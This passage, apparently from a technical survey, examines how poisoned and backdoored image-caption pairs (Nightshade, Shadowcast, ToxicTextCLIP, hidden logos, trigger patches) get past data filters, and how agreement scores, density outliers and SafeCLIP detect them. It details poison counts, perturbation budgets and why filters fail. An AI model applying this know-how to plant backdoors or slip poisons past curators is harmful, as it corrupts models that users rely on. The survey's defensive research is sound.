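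The method may not work as well on captions. A class label names one object, but a caption like "our summer holiday" names none. ChatGPT writes its questions only once per class, whereas every new caption would need its own. At six to eight questions per image, a billion pairs would also need six to eight billion answers. Zhu and colleagues note that the method is unsuitable for poisons whose labels are correct.

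### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

The other pairs in a dataset also provide evidence about whether a caption is right. If a lighthouse photo has a caption about a teapot, one can look up the most similar photos and see that their captions are about lighthouses. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, added this to the ordinary CLIP comparison. Their suspicion score for an image *x* with caption *y* is

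$$s = d(x,y) + \beta\, s_{\text{image}} + \gamma\, s_{\text{text}}$$

Here *d(x,y)* is the cosine distance between the image and its caption. To get $s_{\text{image}}$, the method finds the images nearest to *x* (30 in the standard setting) and averages the distance between their captions and *y*. To get $s_{\text{text}}$, it finds the captions nearest to *y* and averages the distance between their images and *x*. Neighbours count for less if they are far away or if their own captions fit badly. The constants β and γ weight the two neighbour terms, and both are 5 in the standard setting.

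They swapped 40% of the captions in four datasets for captions from other images, often choosing ones about a similar subject to make the errors harder to spot. They also adapted Zhu and colleagues' question method to captions, tried asking the vision-language model LLaVA directly, and included CapFilt, a caption checker that had trained on clean COCO captions. These are the AUCs for detecting the swapped captions:

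| Method | Flickr30k | COCO | Film posters with plot summaries | Chest X-rays with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.851 | 0.641 |
| LEMoN, standard settings | 0.936 | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.663 |
| LEMoN, tuned on labelled errors | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.860 | 0.704 |
| VDC, adapted to captions | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.805 | 0.508 |
| LLaVA, asked directly | 0.793 | 0.803 | 0.584 | 0.539 |
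| CapFilt | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.827 | 0.497 |

The plain CLIP score holds up surprisingly well. LEMoN needs 100 to 500 examples of known errors for tuning, which a curator looking for poison won't have unless they are planted for the purpose. Without them, LEMoN did slightly worse than the CLIP score on three of the four datasets. CapFilt was excellent on everyday photographs but no better than guessing on X-rays. The vision-language models here are several years old. Current ones understand pictures much better, so this approach would probably do better today than its two rows suggest.

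A swapped caption is usually an isolated mistake, so most of its neighbours are fairly reliable for checking it. In the targeted attack by Carlini and Terzis, however, the same image appears many times with different captions about the same wrong subject, so each poison's nearest neighbours are other poisons whose captions agree with it. LEMoN gives less weight to neighbours whose captions fit badly, which should help somewhat, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on planted pairs.

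In the LEMoN paper's test on datasets as published, with no errors added, a person checked the 200 pairs that each method ranked most suspicious. In Flickr30k, 41% of LEMoN's picks had wrong captions, compared with 32.5% of the CLIP score's. In COCO the figures were 25.5% and 19.5%. Most of the pairs that each method picked were therefore fine.

### Can the scoring model be trusted?

Nearly all of these methods rely on a model trained on web data, which an attacker may also have poisoned. A scorer trained on bad data can still recognise bad pairs, as long as the errors are random and largely cancel out. Zhang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on chest X-rays with 40% of the reports swapped at random, then used it to find the swapped reports. Its AUC was 0.788, better than the 0.668 of a medical CLIP model trained on other data, but well below the 0.908 of a model trained on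 clean X-ray reports.

Poisons don't cancel out in this way. If a scorer has learned that a certain lighthouse photo is a teapot, it will give that photo a high score with a teapot caption and let the poison through. This could happen even if the attacker never targeted the scorer. Many public CLIP models were trained on LAION's lists of image addresses, and many new models are too. Someone who bought an expired domain on such a list a few years ago could have fed the same pictures to the scorer's trainers and to the people now using the scorer as a filter.

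The closest thing to a test of filtering with a backdoored CLIP model is by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*. They planted backdoors in a CLIP model and used it to help clean a poisoned CIFAR-10. In the worst case, where the CLIP model had the same trigger and target class as the poisoned data, the attack succeeded 0.1% of the time after the defence. Accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.8% when the CLIP model had an unrelated trigger.

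This offers limited reassurance about filters that use only the CLIP score, because Xu and colleagues' method also uses a second signal. They train a model on the suspicious data, and it learns images with a trigger unusually quickly. They credit this signal with catching the poisons that the compromised CLIP could not help detect. Nobody seems to have published a test of filtering image-caption pairs with a poisoned CLIP alone.

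A scorer can also fail because it recognises a subject poorly. Xu and colleagues tested their method on 17 datasets, including one of photographed house numbers. The clean CLIP model recognised only 13.4% of the digits, where guessing would get about 10%, and one of the three attacks still succeeded every time after the defence. Against the other two, the second signal made up for most of CLIP's weakness. This suggests that agreement filters on a web crawl will be least reliable for subjects the scorer recognises poorly.

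A CLIP model used as a scorer can show signs of a backdoor even if nobody has tampered with it. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches CLIP text encoders for hidden triggers by looking for a vector that, when inserted into any caption, pulls the caption's embedding to one fixed place. The search found such vectors in OpenAI's official CLIP, where nobody is known to have planted a backdoor. These vectors exist inside the model and need not match any word a person could type, so they are not evidence of poisoning, but they make it harder to tell a tampered scorer from a clean one. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by how the search behaves around the solution, and reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 89.9% on 3,600 models.

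Their scan takes about five minutes on one graphics card, so a curator could easily run it on a scorer before using that scorer to filter a billion pairs. However, the scan covers only triggers in text, and Carlini and Terzis planted their backdoors in images. A curator can also score the pairs with two models trained on different data and closely inspect the pairs that get conflicting scores, since an attacker would then have to poison both models.

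## Plausible poisons, whose image and caption agree

A scorer that rated every pair as a careful person would, and that nobody had tampered with, would remove every mismatched poison. It would still keep the altered teapot photograph captioned "a blue teapot", because a person would see nothing wrong with that pair.

### How a matching pair can teach something false

A model trains on the numbers that its encoder computes from the pixels, and faint changes spread over many pixels can shift those numbers a long way without changing what a person sees. Let *x* be the original teapot photograph, *x′* the altered copy and *z* a photograph of a lighthouse. The alteration does its work unnoticed if *x′* looks like *x* to a person and

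$$E_{\text{score}}(x') \approx E_{\text{score}}(x), \qquad E_{\text{train}}(x') \approx E_{\text{train}}(z)$$

where $E_{\text{score}}$ is the filter's image encoder and $E_{\text{train}}$ is the encoder of the model in training. The caption is true, and the filter's encoder still places the picture among the teapots. Training, however, links the word "teapot" to an embedding that belongs with the lighthouses. After enough such pairs, the model may call real lighthouses teapots, and an image generator may draw a lighthouse when somebody asks for a teapot. This works best when training starts from an existing encoder, because the attacker can then study that encoder, or a similar one, in advance.

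In a backdoor attack, the caption can be true and the trigger visible, as in photographs of real teapots with the yellow star in the corner. The "label-consistent" attack that Chen and colleagues tested works this way, and the CLIP score had a lower AUC on it than on the other three attacks listed earlier.

An attacker can even do without altered pictures and false captions altogether, by changing which genuine pictures the dataset contains. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, swapped genuine images for other genuine images so that two features appeared together more often. Suppose that 10% of a dataset's pictures show a lighthouse and 20% show a storm, and that the two are unrelated. The shares before and after such a swap might be:

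| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 2% → 8% | 8% → 2% | 10% |
| No lighthouse | 18% → 12% | 72% → 78% | 90% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Lighthouses and storms are each as common as before, but 80% of the lighthouses are now in storms, up from 20%. Mohus and colleagues made this kind of change to sets of celebrity portraits and food pictures, then trained image generators on them. In one case, the correlation between an open mouth and lipstick in the generated faces rose from 0.13 to 0.48, while the frequency of each feature and the quality of the images stayed about the same.

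However, in the test that varied the attacker's share of the images, the effect was statistically significant only when that share exceeded 10%. An attacker would not reach that share of a billion-pair crawl by buying expired domains. Poisoning an association that concerns only a rare subject might take far fewer images, but Mohus and colleagues did not test that.

### Borderline cases

A true but one-sided caption is harder to classify. A cereal company might caption thousands of product photographs "part of a nutritious breakfast", which fits the pictures and which many people would accept. These pairs are poison if the company wrote the captions to influence AI models, and ordinary advertising otherwise. Because the files are the same either way, no filter can tell the two apart from the data, and the curator can only decide whether to include advertising copy at all.

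A caption can also mislead by leaving something out. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) blended a brand's logo into the objects in existing pictures and left the captions alone. A caption describing a backpack is still true when the backpack has a small logo on it, so these pairs count as plausible poisons. The average CLIP score changed by only 0.008, less than a tenth of the gap that Yang and colleagues found between clean pairs and mismatched poisons.

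A well-written caption on the wrong picture is not a plausible poison, because the image and caption don't agree. Plausibility also depends on who or what checks the pair. The altered teapot is plausible to any person, but a scorer with the same encoder as the model in training might rate it as badly mismatched with its caption. A defender may therefore be able to catch a pair with one filter that passes another.

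### Testing filters on Nightshade

The most informative filter tests come from *Nightshade* (2023), in which Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago attacked image generators so that, for example, a prompt for a dog would produce a cat. They began with mismatched poisons, which pair captions about dogs with pictures of cats. Against a generator they trained from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 500 of these poisons succeeded about 80% of the time and 1,000 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

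Nightshade instead starts with real pictures of dogs and alters them slightly so that the generator's image encoder places them near cats. About 50 of these poisons achieved a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 achieved more than 84%. The plausible poisons were therefore stronger as well as harder to notice, partly because Nightshade aimed them all at clear, typical images of cats, whereas ordinary pictures of dogs vary widely.

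Attacks this small can work because even common subjects make up little of the data. LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-pair subset of LAION-5B, mentions dogs in about 0.1% of its captions, and more than 92% of its nouns appear with fewer than 240,000 images each. The number of poisons that Nightshade needed grew in proportion to the clean data about the subject, at about 2% of it, whereas Souly and colleagues found that backdoors in language models needed a near-constant number. A rare trigger phrase appears in almost no clean data, while Nightshade has to override what the model learns from all the clean images of a subject such as dogs.

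For the filter tests, Shan and colleagues planted 300 poisons for each subject they attacked. They made things fairly easy for the defender, who knew how the attack made its poisons and had the model used to make them. These are the results with a cut that also removed 10% of clean pairs:

| Filter | Poisons | Recall | Precision | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-caption agreement | Mismatched | 89% | 91% | – |
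| Image-caption agreement | Nightshade | 47% | 63% | under 4% |
| High training loss | Nightshade | 47% | 73% | under 5% |
| Unusual gradients | Nightshade | under 32% | – | – |

With 47% recall, the agreement filter removes 141 of the 300 poisons and leaves 159, about three times the 50 or so that Nightshade needs to succeed most of the time. It would have to catch 83% to leave only 50. The same filter would leave only 33 of 300 poisons whose captions don't match their images, far too few for an attack that needs 500.

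The precision figures are possible only if poisons made up roughly a quarter to a half of the tested pairs. In a training set of a million pairs with 300 Nightshade poisons, the agreement filter's precision would be about 0.14%.

The loss filter measured how badly a clean, already trained generator predicted each pair, and removed the worst-predicted pairs. Poisons should have high loss because they contradict what the generator has learned, but many benign web pairs also have high loss because they are noisy and varied. The gradient filter was tested on a dataset where 1% of the pairs were poisons. It searched for outliers in the change that each pair would make to the model's parameters, and performed worst of all the filters.

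Shan and colleagues also considered checking how often each subject appears, since 300 extra pairs about dogs might show up as a jump. To see how much the counts vary by chance, they drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19% of subjects differed by over 30% between the two samples. Yet 300 poisons changed the count by less than 30% for more than 91% of the subjects they attacked. An alarm set at 30% would therefore go off for about one subject in five without any attack and miss nine out of ten attacks. These figures also assume that the mix of subjects on the web is stable, but a news event can multiply the pictures of one subject overnight. In the team's remaining test, replacing every caption with a machine-written one also barely weakened the attack.

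Shan and colleagues think the agreement filter probably fails because the scorer and the generator use different features of the image. A model like CLIP learns to match pictures with text, so its encoder mostly responds to what the picture is about. A generator's image encoder learns to compress a picture and rebuild it, so it keeps much more fine detail, which is where the alterations are. A change tuned to the generator's encoder may hardly affect the scorer's. They did not test this directly, though it fits their numbers. They suggest that trainers could build a customised agreement filter that responds to the same features as the generator, and leave that for future work.

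The generators in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, but newer ones are also vulnerable. *The Alignment Illusion* included Nightshade as a comparison when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in late 2024. The attacker's concept appeared in 52–94% of the images for the targeted prompts, depending on the subject, compared with 0–9% from the clean model. Later clean training on human preferences gradually weakened an attack planted during fine-tuning, so these figures may overstate the harm to a finished product.

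### Accurate text on altered pictures

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to vision-language models. One attack was meant to make such a model, LLaVA-1.5, misidentify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The poisons were photographs of Biden, correctly described in the accompanying text, with each colour value changed by at most 8 steps out of 255. These changes were enough for the model's image encoder to place the pictures near photographs of Trump. A reader checking the text against the picture would find nothing wrong.

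They also tried to change the opinions in the model's answers. In one task, the poisons were pictures of nutritious meals with texts that explained at length why the food was healthy. The texts were one-sided but true, but the pictures had been altered so that the encoder embedded them near junk food. As a result, the model learned to describe junk food as healthy. A filter that checks the claims in the text would miss these poisons, because only the pictures were altered.

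Xu and colleagues mixed the poisons into 3,500 clean pairs used to fine-tune the model. With 50 poisons, or 1.4% of the data, the model misidentified Trump as Biden more than 95% of the time, and in a second task it mistook a car's engine warning light for its low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Its scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed. Poisons made with a different vision-language model also worked, though usually less well. The dataset was much smaller than a web crawl, and the poisons were more concentrated in it. The image encoder also stayed fixed during training, which helps the attacker.

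They tested two treatments that might weaken the alterations, applying each to every picture, clean or poisoned. The attack remained effective in all four tasks when they randomly cropped and resized the pictures during training, and in three of the four when they compressed them as JPEG files. They did not try to filter out the poisons, and they identified defences as a gap for future research.

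People are unlikely to notice alterations of this size. *The Alignment Illusion* poisoned preference data under the same limit of 8 steps in 255, and three people inspected 120 of the altered pairs. Their combined verdict was that one pair looked odd, although individual reviewers flagged up to 7.5% of the pairs.

### Natural captions on the wrong picture

*ToxicTextCLIP* leaves the image unchanged and pairs it with a fluent caption describing something else. Its text generator favours captions whose incidental details also suit the false subject, because details that suit a different subject weaken the association. By the definitions used here, these are mismatched poisons with plausible text.

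The team used perplexity to measure how natural the captions were, with lower values indicating more natural text. Perplexity averaged 409 for the poisoned captions and 755 for ordinary web captions, which are often repetitive or ungrammatical. A filter that removes the most awkward text would therefore discard ordinary captions first and leave a dataset with a slightly higher share of poison.

In the targeted attack, the team chose 24 pictures, wrote 35 false captions for each and trained CLIP on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The attack succeeded for 23 of the 24 pictures, compared with 15 for the earlier method of Yang and colleagues, which reuses existing captions. The team then tested three defences, all of which act during or after training:

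| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8% |
| RoCLIP | Trains each image with the most similar caption from a pool, which may not be its own | 70.8% |
| SafeCLIP | Sorts pairs into safe and risky during training and treats them differently | 64.2% |
| CleanCLIP | Retrains the finished model on 100,000 clean pairs | 75.0% |

SafeCLIP also did best against a backdoor that used a rare word as its trigger. Searches with the trigger ranked the attacker's images first 93% of the time without a defence and 30% of the time with SafeCLIP. The paper does not test a CLIP-score filter before training, which would have been useful because the captions plainly do not describe the pictures. If the filter caught 89% of them, as it did with Shan and colleagues' mismatched poisons, about four of the 35 captions per picture would remain. That might be too few for the attack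 to work, although an attacker could plant more.

*ToxicTextCLIP* suggests using a language model to look for small oddities in the text, and checking whether each thing a caption mentions is visible in the picture. The second idea seems more promising because the captions are so fluent.

### Can a filter judge one pair at a time?

A filter that evaluates each image-caption pair separately has to treat a poison the same way as an identical pair that an honest person could have posted. Its recall on such poisons therefore equals its false positive rate on the honest pairs they copy, however good its scorer is. This holds without exception for the swapped portraits of Mohus and colleagues, where every picture is genuine, and for the cereal company's captions.

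Hidden logos are hard to spot when each image is judged on its own. Jang and colleagues showed people 25 images with a hidden logo, mixed with 25 originals, and asked which were fit for training. The reviewers rarely rejected the altered images. GPT-4o rejected somewhat more of them, but not many more than it wrongly rejected among the originals. A backpack with a logo on it looks normal, and becomes suspicious only when the same unfamiliar logo also appears on a mug, a shop sign and a surfboard.

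The argument is much weaker for Nightshade and *Shadowcast*. No camera produces their exact pixels, so some rule may separate them from clean images, even though the agreement filter does not. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on examples they made with the publicly available protection tools. In testing, it found 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to the distortions being more regular than natural image content. However, the detector needs examples to learn from, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden will not publish the tool that makes them.

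A scorer closer to the model in training, as Shan and colleagues propose, would work even if the curator didn't know the attacker's tool. Whatever the method, the poisons work only if they shift the image's embedding in the encoder the trained model uses, so a scorer built on that encoder should detect the shift. *Shadowcast* would make a good test. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder comes from a CLIP model, so one could score the poisons with that CLIP and see whether an altered photograph of Biden still matches a text about Biden. Xu and colleagues did not try this. The approach may also work when the curator doesn't know the exact encoder. Nightshade poisons made with one generator succeeded 72–90% of the time against others, so the generators must share many of the features that the attack exploits.

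A scorer that resembles the generator is not enough. The loss filter in the Nightshade tests used a clean, trained generator and still caught only 47% of the poisons, because benign web pairs also have high losses. A customised scorer would need a signal that better separates the two. It might look for images that CLIP and the generator's encoder associate with different subjects, but nobody seems to have tested this on poisoned web data.

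The other reply is to look for patterns across pairs. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o several pictures at once and asked what they had in common, it could pick out the repeated logo, and it then kept finding the logo in further pictures. They considered this too expensive for large datasets and left a cheaper method to later work. The attack also needed many poisons, so there is repetition to find. For ordinary prompts, the logo appeared in only 45% of generated images when every fine-tuning picture contained it, and in 10.5% when a quarter did. But when the attacker tied the logo to one subject, such as backpacks, poisoning 5% of the data was enough to make it appear in 48.5% of generated images.

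To catch the swapped portraits, a filter would have to know how often each pair of features normally appears together. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs, and the attacker may choose a feature that nobody thought to label. Examining the whole dataset may also miss poison with a less regular pattern. In experiments on language models, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoned training text could survive defences that compare many examples before deciding what to remove.

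## Outliers in embedding space

A filter can also ignore the caption and compare each image with the other images in the dataset. This is appealing for catching plausible poisons, because an accurate caption doesn't hide them from the filter. The curator trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, embeds each image with it, and deletes the images with few close neighbors. This works very well against many backdoors, but the curator has to train a model on possibly poisoned data before filtering it.

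### Why backdoored images sit apart

Suppose that 300 of 3 million pictures have the yellow star in the corner and a caption about teapots, but show dogs, buses and beaches. The star is the only thing they share that predicts the captions, so the image encoder learns to respond strongly to it and less to the dog or the bus. In embedding space, the starred pictures move away from other pictures of the same subjects. They don't have to end up near pictures of real teapots either, because the loss only requires each one to be closer to its teapot caption than to the other captions in the batch. Clean pictures have no star, so few of them end up in the same region.

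Carlini and Terzis found that the starred pictures lie close together in embedding space, so whether they look isolated depends on which images the filter searches for neighbours. If it searches all 3 million, a starred picture has 299 close neighbours and looks like part of an ordinary small group. If it searches a random sample of 2,000, that sample contains only 0.2 starred pictures on average, so a starred picture's nearest neighbours are nearly all clean and far away.

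This method stops working if the poison is common. At a poison rate of 1%, a sample of 2,000 contains about 20 starred pictures, enough to fill one another's lists of 16 nearest neighbours. The curator could use smaller samples or longer lists, but would have to guess the poison rate to choose the right size. The problem is unlikely to arise on a web crawl, where poisons are probably very rare.

### Detectors that need class labels

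The idea of looking for odd groups in a model's embeddings is older than CLIP. Two well-known methods from 2018 do it for ordinary image classifiers. Activation Clustering splits the images of each class into two groups and suspects a group that is much smaller than the other. Spectral Signatures averages the embeddings of a class, finds the direction *v* in which they vary most, and gives each image the score

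$$\left((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\right)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the image's embedding and $\bar r$ is the class average. If a class contains real teapots plus a batch of starred dogs, the difference between the two groups tends to dominate the variation, so the dogs get the high scores. The user also has to guess how many poisons to remove.

Both methods benefit from labels because grouping images by label concentrates the poison. In a dataset of 50,000 images split equally into ten classes, 500 poisons are 1% of the data. If all of them are labeled "teapot", they are about 9% of the images with that label, enough to influence the average and the main direction of variation.

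Web captions provide no such classes. Most are unique, so grouping images by exact caption mostly gives groups of one. A curator could sort captions by subject, but many name no subject and "a teapot beside a sleeping dog" names two. Without classes, the 300 starred pictures have to stand out among 3 million.

### Measuring how isolated an image is

Density scores do not need labels. The simplest is the *k*-distance, the distance from an image's embedding to that of its *k*-th nearest neighbour. An isolated image has a larger *k*-distance than one in a crowded region.

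Used alone, this would also remove rare but honest subjects. Forty orchid photographs may be spread thinly, so that each has a large *k*-distance although none is unusual for an orchid. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing an image's *k*-distance with those of its neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,NN_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

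Here *q* is the image being scored and $NN_k(q)$ is the set of its *k* nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the image is about as isolated as the images around it.

With *k* = 3, suppose a suspicious image has a *k*-distance of 0.8 and its neighbours have *k*-distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The ratios are 2, 1.6 and 2, so the image scores about 1.9. A clean image with a *k*-distance of 0.4 and the same neighbours has ratios of 1, 0.8 and 1, and scores about 0.9. If an orchid image and its neighbours all have *k*-distances of 0.8, the orchid image scores 1 and the filter keeps it.

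SLOF understates the difference, though, because it compares distances and not densities. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of points within it. On a plane it quadruples the number, and in *d* dimensions it multiplies it by $2^d$. An image whose *k*-distance is twice that of its neighbours is therefore in a region that is $2^d$ times as sparse. CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the images near any one point usually vary in far fewer independent ways. An estimate of that smaller number is the local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID:

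$$\text{LID}(q) = \left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,NN_k(q)} \log\frac{\text{dist}(q,o)}{k\text{-dist}(q)}\right)^{-1}$$

If an image's three neighbours are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the logarithms of the ratios are −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.33, so the LID is about 3. The dimension-aware outlier score (DAO) uses each neighbour's LID as an exponent:

$$\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,NN_k(q)} \left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}(o)}$$

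If all three neighbours have a LID of 3, the suspicious image's ratios become 8, 4.1 and 8, and its score rises from 1.9 to 6.7. The clean image's score falls slightly, from 0.93 to 0.84. In effect, DAO estimates how many times more crowded the neighbours' surroundings are than the image's own.

### Results on Conceptual Captions

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested these scores on 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. They planted backdoors with a wide range of triggers:

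- a small patch
- a second picture blended faintly over the first
- a photo filter that changes the colours ("Nashville")
- a pattern of wavy stripes (SIG)
- a slight warping of the whole image (WaNet)
- a clean-label trigger, on images that already fit the target
- two mixtures of several triggers at once

One study trained a CLIP model on the poisoned data and used it to score every image. With ResNet-50 as the image encoder, the AUC was mostly above 97%. After the study removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data, the attack success rate was under 1% for most triggers.

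An AUC of 97% guarantees that a threshold removing 10% of clean pairs also removes at least 70% of the poisons, by the same argument as for CLIP scores. The low attack success suggests that the filter usually removed more than that.

The scores were weaker with ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image encoder. Its AUC on the clean-label trigger was about 71%, so on average 29% of clean images ranked as more suspicious than a poisoned one. Removing the top-ranked 10% of images is therefore not guaranteed to catch the poisons. The transformer may have learned this trigger less firmly and so moved the poisons less. If so, the attack might also be weaker on that encoder, and the low AUC would matter less.

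Huang and colleagues also tested three existing detectors, and the density scores did better than all of them. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags examples that a model learns unusually fast. Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of an image that still produces the model's output, which may be just the star in an image of a dog with a star on it. SafeCLIP's detector uses the similarity between image and caption early in training. ABL and Cognitive Distillation were developed for supervised learning, where each image has a class label, and methods from that setting can fail on CLIP.

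### The model must learn the backdoor first

The small yellow star moves a dog picture away from other dog pictures in embedding space only if the model has learned to respond to it. A CLIP model that never trained on the poisoned data would place the picture among the other dogs. To use density scores, a curator must therefore train a model on the suspect data, score the data, remove the outliers, and train again from scratch on what remains.

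The first model could be smaller than the final one, but Carlini and Terzis's backdoor failed in very small models, so a first model that small might not learn a poison that a larger one would. A public CLIP model would avoid the extra training, but it should be useless unless it was trained on the same poison.

This may explain why the detector by Huang and colleagues did poorly when Li and colleagues compared filters on 19 attacks. On average, it caught only 7.4% of the poisons and removed 3.8% of the clean pairs. For an ordinary patch trigger, it caught 4.8% of the poisons and removed 4.95% of the clean pairs, which is no better than deleting pairs at random. An AUC of 97% would guarantee at least 40% recall at that false positive rate.

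Li and colleagues write that they ran the competing methods with the official implementations and recommended settings where available. They don't say which model supplied the embeddings for the density detector. Their own filter used a frozen CLIP, which they did not train further, and their setup assumes that the defender cannot observe the final model's behaviour after training. If they ran the density detector on the same frozen CLIP, it could not have found a new trigger.

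Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They measured how crowded the region around each image was in fixed, pretrained embeddings, and set a threshold that removed 5% of clean pairs. It caught only 3–7% of the poisons from four of the five attacks, but 75% of those from MP-Nav, which selects its poisoned images from one visual neighbourhood. Their own filter also depended heavily on the choice of model, and its recall on BadCLIP++ fell from 100% to 1% when they replaced one frozen CLIP encoder with another.

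The frozen encoder is probably not the whole explanation, because the corpora were also smaller and more heavily poisoned than a web crawl. The results for BadCLIP++ imply about 300 poisons in 100,000 pairs, or 30 times the 0.01% rate. If the detector searched the whole corpus for neighbours, each poison could have had many other poisons nearby. Separating these causes would require training a CLIP model on each poisoned corpus, running the detector on its embeddings, and repeating the run with a frozen model and the same search settings.

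Several of the 19 attacks would also be hard to detect by density with any encoder. If the detector searches the whole dataset and a targeted image has more than *k* exact copies, its *k*-distance is 0, so it appears to be in the densest possible region. The detector removed nothing from the targeted-poisoning corpus.

Nightshade should cause a different problem, because the image encoder places its altered dog images among cat images, where they have plenty of neighbours. An attacker who knows about density scores can also try to place poisoned images in dense regions. Li and colleagues point to earlier attacks on image classifiers in which poisoned images have embeddings similar to those of clean images but still produce the backdoor.

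### The birthday-cake backdoor

When Huang and colleagues ran their detector on the unmodified Conceptual Captions dataset, it found an existing backdoor. The dataset contained 798 nearly identical pictures, about 0.03% of the data, with the caption "The birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." The backdoor seems accidental. A plausible source is a stock-image site that published many similar pictures under one description.

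The team used the pictures to reconstruct a trigger, a visual pattern that makes the model match an image to the cake caption. The trigger worked on their own CLIP model and on a ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open versions of CLIP. *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, the project's web page, describes the check on a ResNet-50 trained on CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million image-caption pairs. The researchers added the trigger to all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set and offered the cake caption as an additional class. The model matched a high proportion of the images to that caption. The pictures had turned up in a different dataset, but since the trigger worked on this model too, CC12M presumably contains them or something very similar.

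This accident involved more than twice as many pairs as the 300 that Carlini and Terzis planted in a deliberate attack, in a somewhat smaller dataset. The outlier score almost certainly picked out a harmless publisher, but deleting most of the cake pictures would be sensible whether or not an attacker was involved.

The detector could flag the cakes as outliers only if it compared images with a fairly small part of the data at a time. If it compared each cake with the whole dataset, it would find hundreds of near-copies close by, and the cake would not seem isolated. A random sample of 2,000 images would contain 0.7 cakes on average.

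### Sorting pairs during training

Density scores require a model that has already learned the backdoor. SafeCLIP instead tries to separate the poisons before the model learns them. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) introduced the method in *Better Safe than Sorry* and showed that, at a poison rate of 0.01%, a single pass through the data in ordinary CLIP training was enough to make the poisoned pairs' cosine similarities indistinguishable from those of clean pairs.

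SafeCLIP therefore spends its first five epochs training images only against other images and captions only against other captions. This groups similar content, so a lighthouse photo moves towards other lighthouses and its false teapot caption moves towards other captions about teapots. Identical images, or images with the same trigger, could form a tight group at this stage. To prevent this, SafeCLIP matches each image with its nearest neighbour in a changing random pool instead of the usual altered copy of itself.

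The next step is one epoch of ordinary CLIP training on all pairs, with a learning rate about a hundredth of the normal one, so each training step changes the model very little. These small changes are enough to link the large groups of lighthouse photos and lighthouse captions, because thousands of pairs push the model in the same direction, but the few pairs that match a lighthouse with a teapot have little effect.

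SafeCLIP then computes the cosine similarity of every pair and fits two bell curves to the results, one for low similarities and one for high. A pair is "safe" if its probability of belonging to the higher curve is above 90%, and "risky" otherwise. The model trains on safe pairs with the normal CLIP loss and continues to train on the images and captions of risky pairs separately. After each epoch, SafeCLIP scores the pairs again and expands the safe set by 1% of the data.

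In a million-pair subset of Conceptual Captions, the safe set initially held 11.4% of the data, and its poison rate was 0.000375%, down from 0.05%. Filtering worked best with a single slow epoch, which let 0.09% of the poisons into the safe set. Without it, 12.3% got in, because the model had not yet linked images and captions well enough for their similarities to mean much. With two slow epochs, 6.8% got in, because the model had begun to learn the false pairs.

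Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on targeted poisoning and four backdoors. On Conceptual Captions, the attacks succeeded 58% to 100% of the time against ordinary CLIP and at most 0.3% of the time against SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP's average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets was 0.9 points higher than ordinary CLIP's. RoCLIP, which reassigns captions during training, also stopped the attacks on this dataset but lost 9.7 points of accuracy. In a longer, 64-epoch run on the million-pair subset, the safe set grew to 80% of the data and both attacks they tried still failed.

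Like the density scores, this approach seems to depend on poisons being rare. At a poison rate of 0.1%, one of the 16 targeted images in the million-pair subset was classified under the attacker's label. At 0.5%, SafeCLIP could no longer separate most of the poisons after the warm-up. These rates are high for a web crawl, so a more serious weakness is that some attacks, such as the fluent captions in *ToxicTextCLIP*, still succeed against SafeCLIP more than half the time.

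SafeCLIP also did badly in tests by Li and colleagues, most of which used subsets of 100,000 pairs. It cut the success rate of BadCLIP++ by 64 points, but the patch backdoor succeeded more often with SafeCLIP than without it. In five of the six attacks, performance on clean data fell by 25 to 77 points. The small datasets may partly explain these results. Yang and colleagues found that after the warm-up, SafeCLIP classified 17.8% of the pairs in the full Conceptual Captions as safe, but only 6.3% of a 100,000-pair subset. That leaves about 6,000 pairs from which the model can start learning to link images with text.

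## Duplicates and altered images

The detector that found the birthday cakes needed a CLIP model trained on the suspect data. Dataset builders have ways to find near-identical pictures with less computation. They mostly use them to save computing, since a model learns little from the thousandth copy of a photo. They can also use the same tools to check whether a downloaded picture is still the one the curators saw.

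### Identical files, similar-looking pictures, similar content

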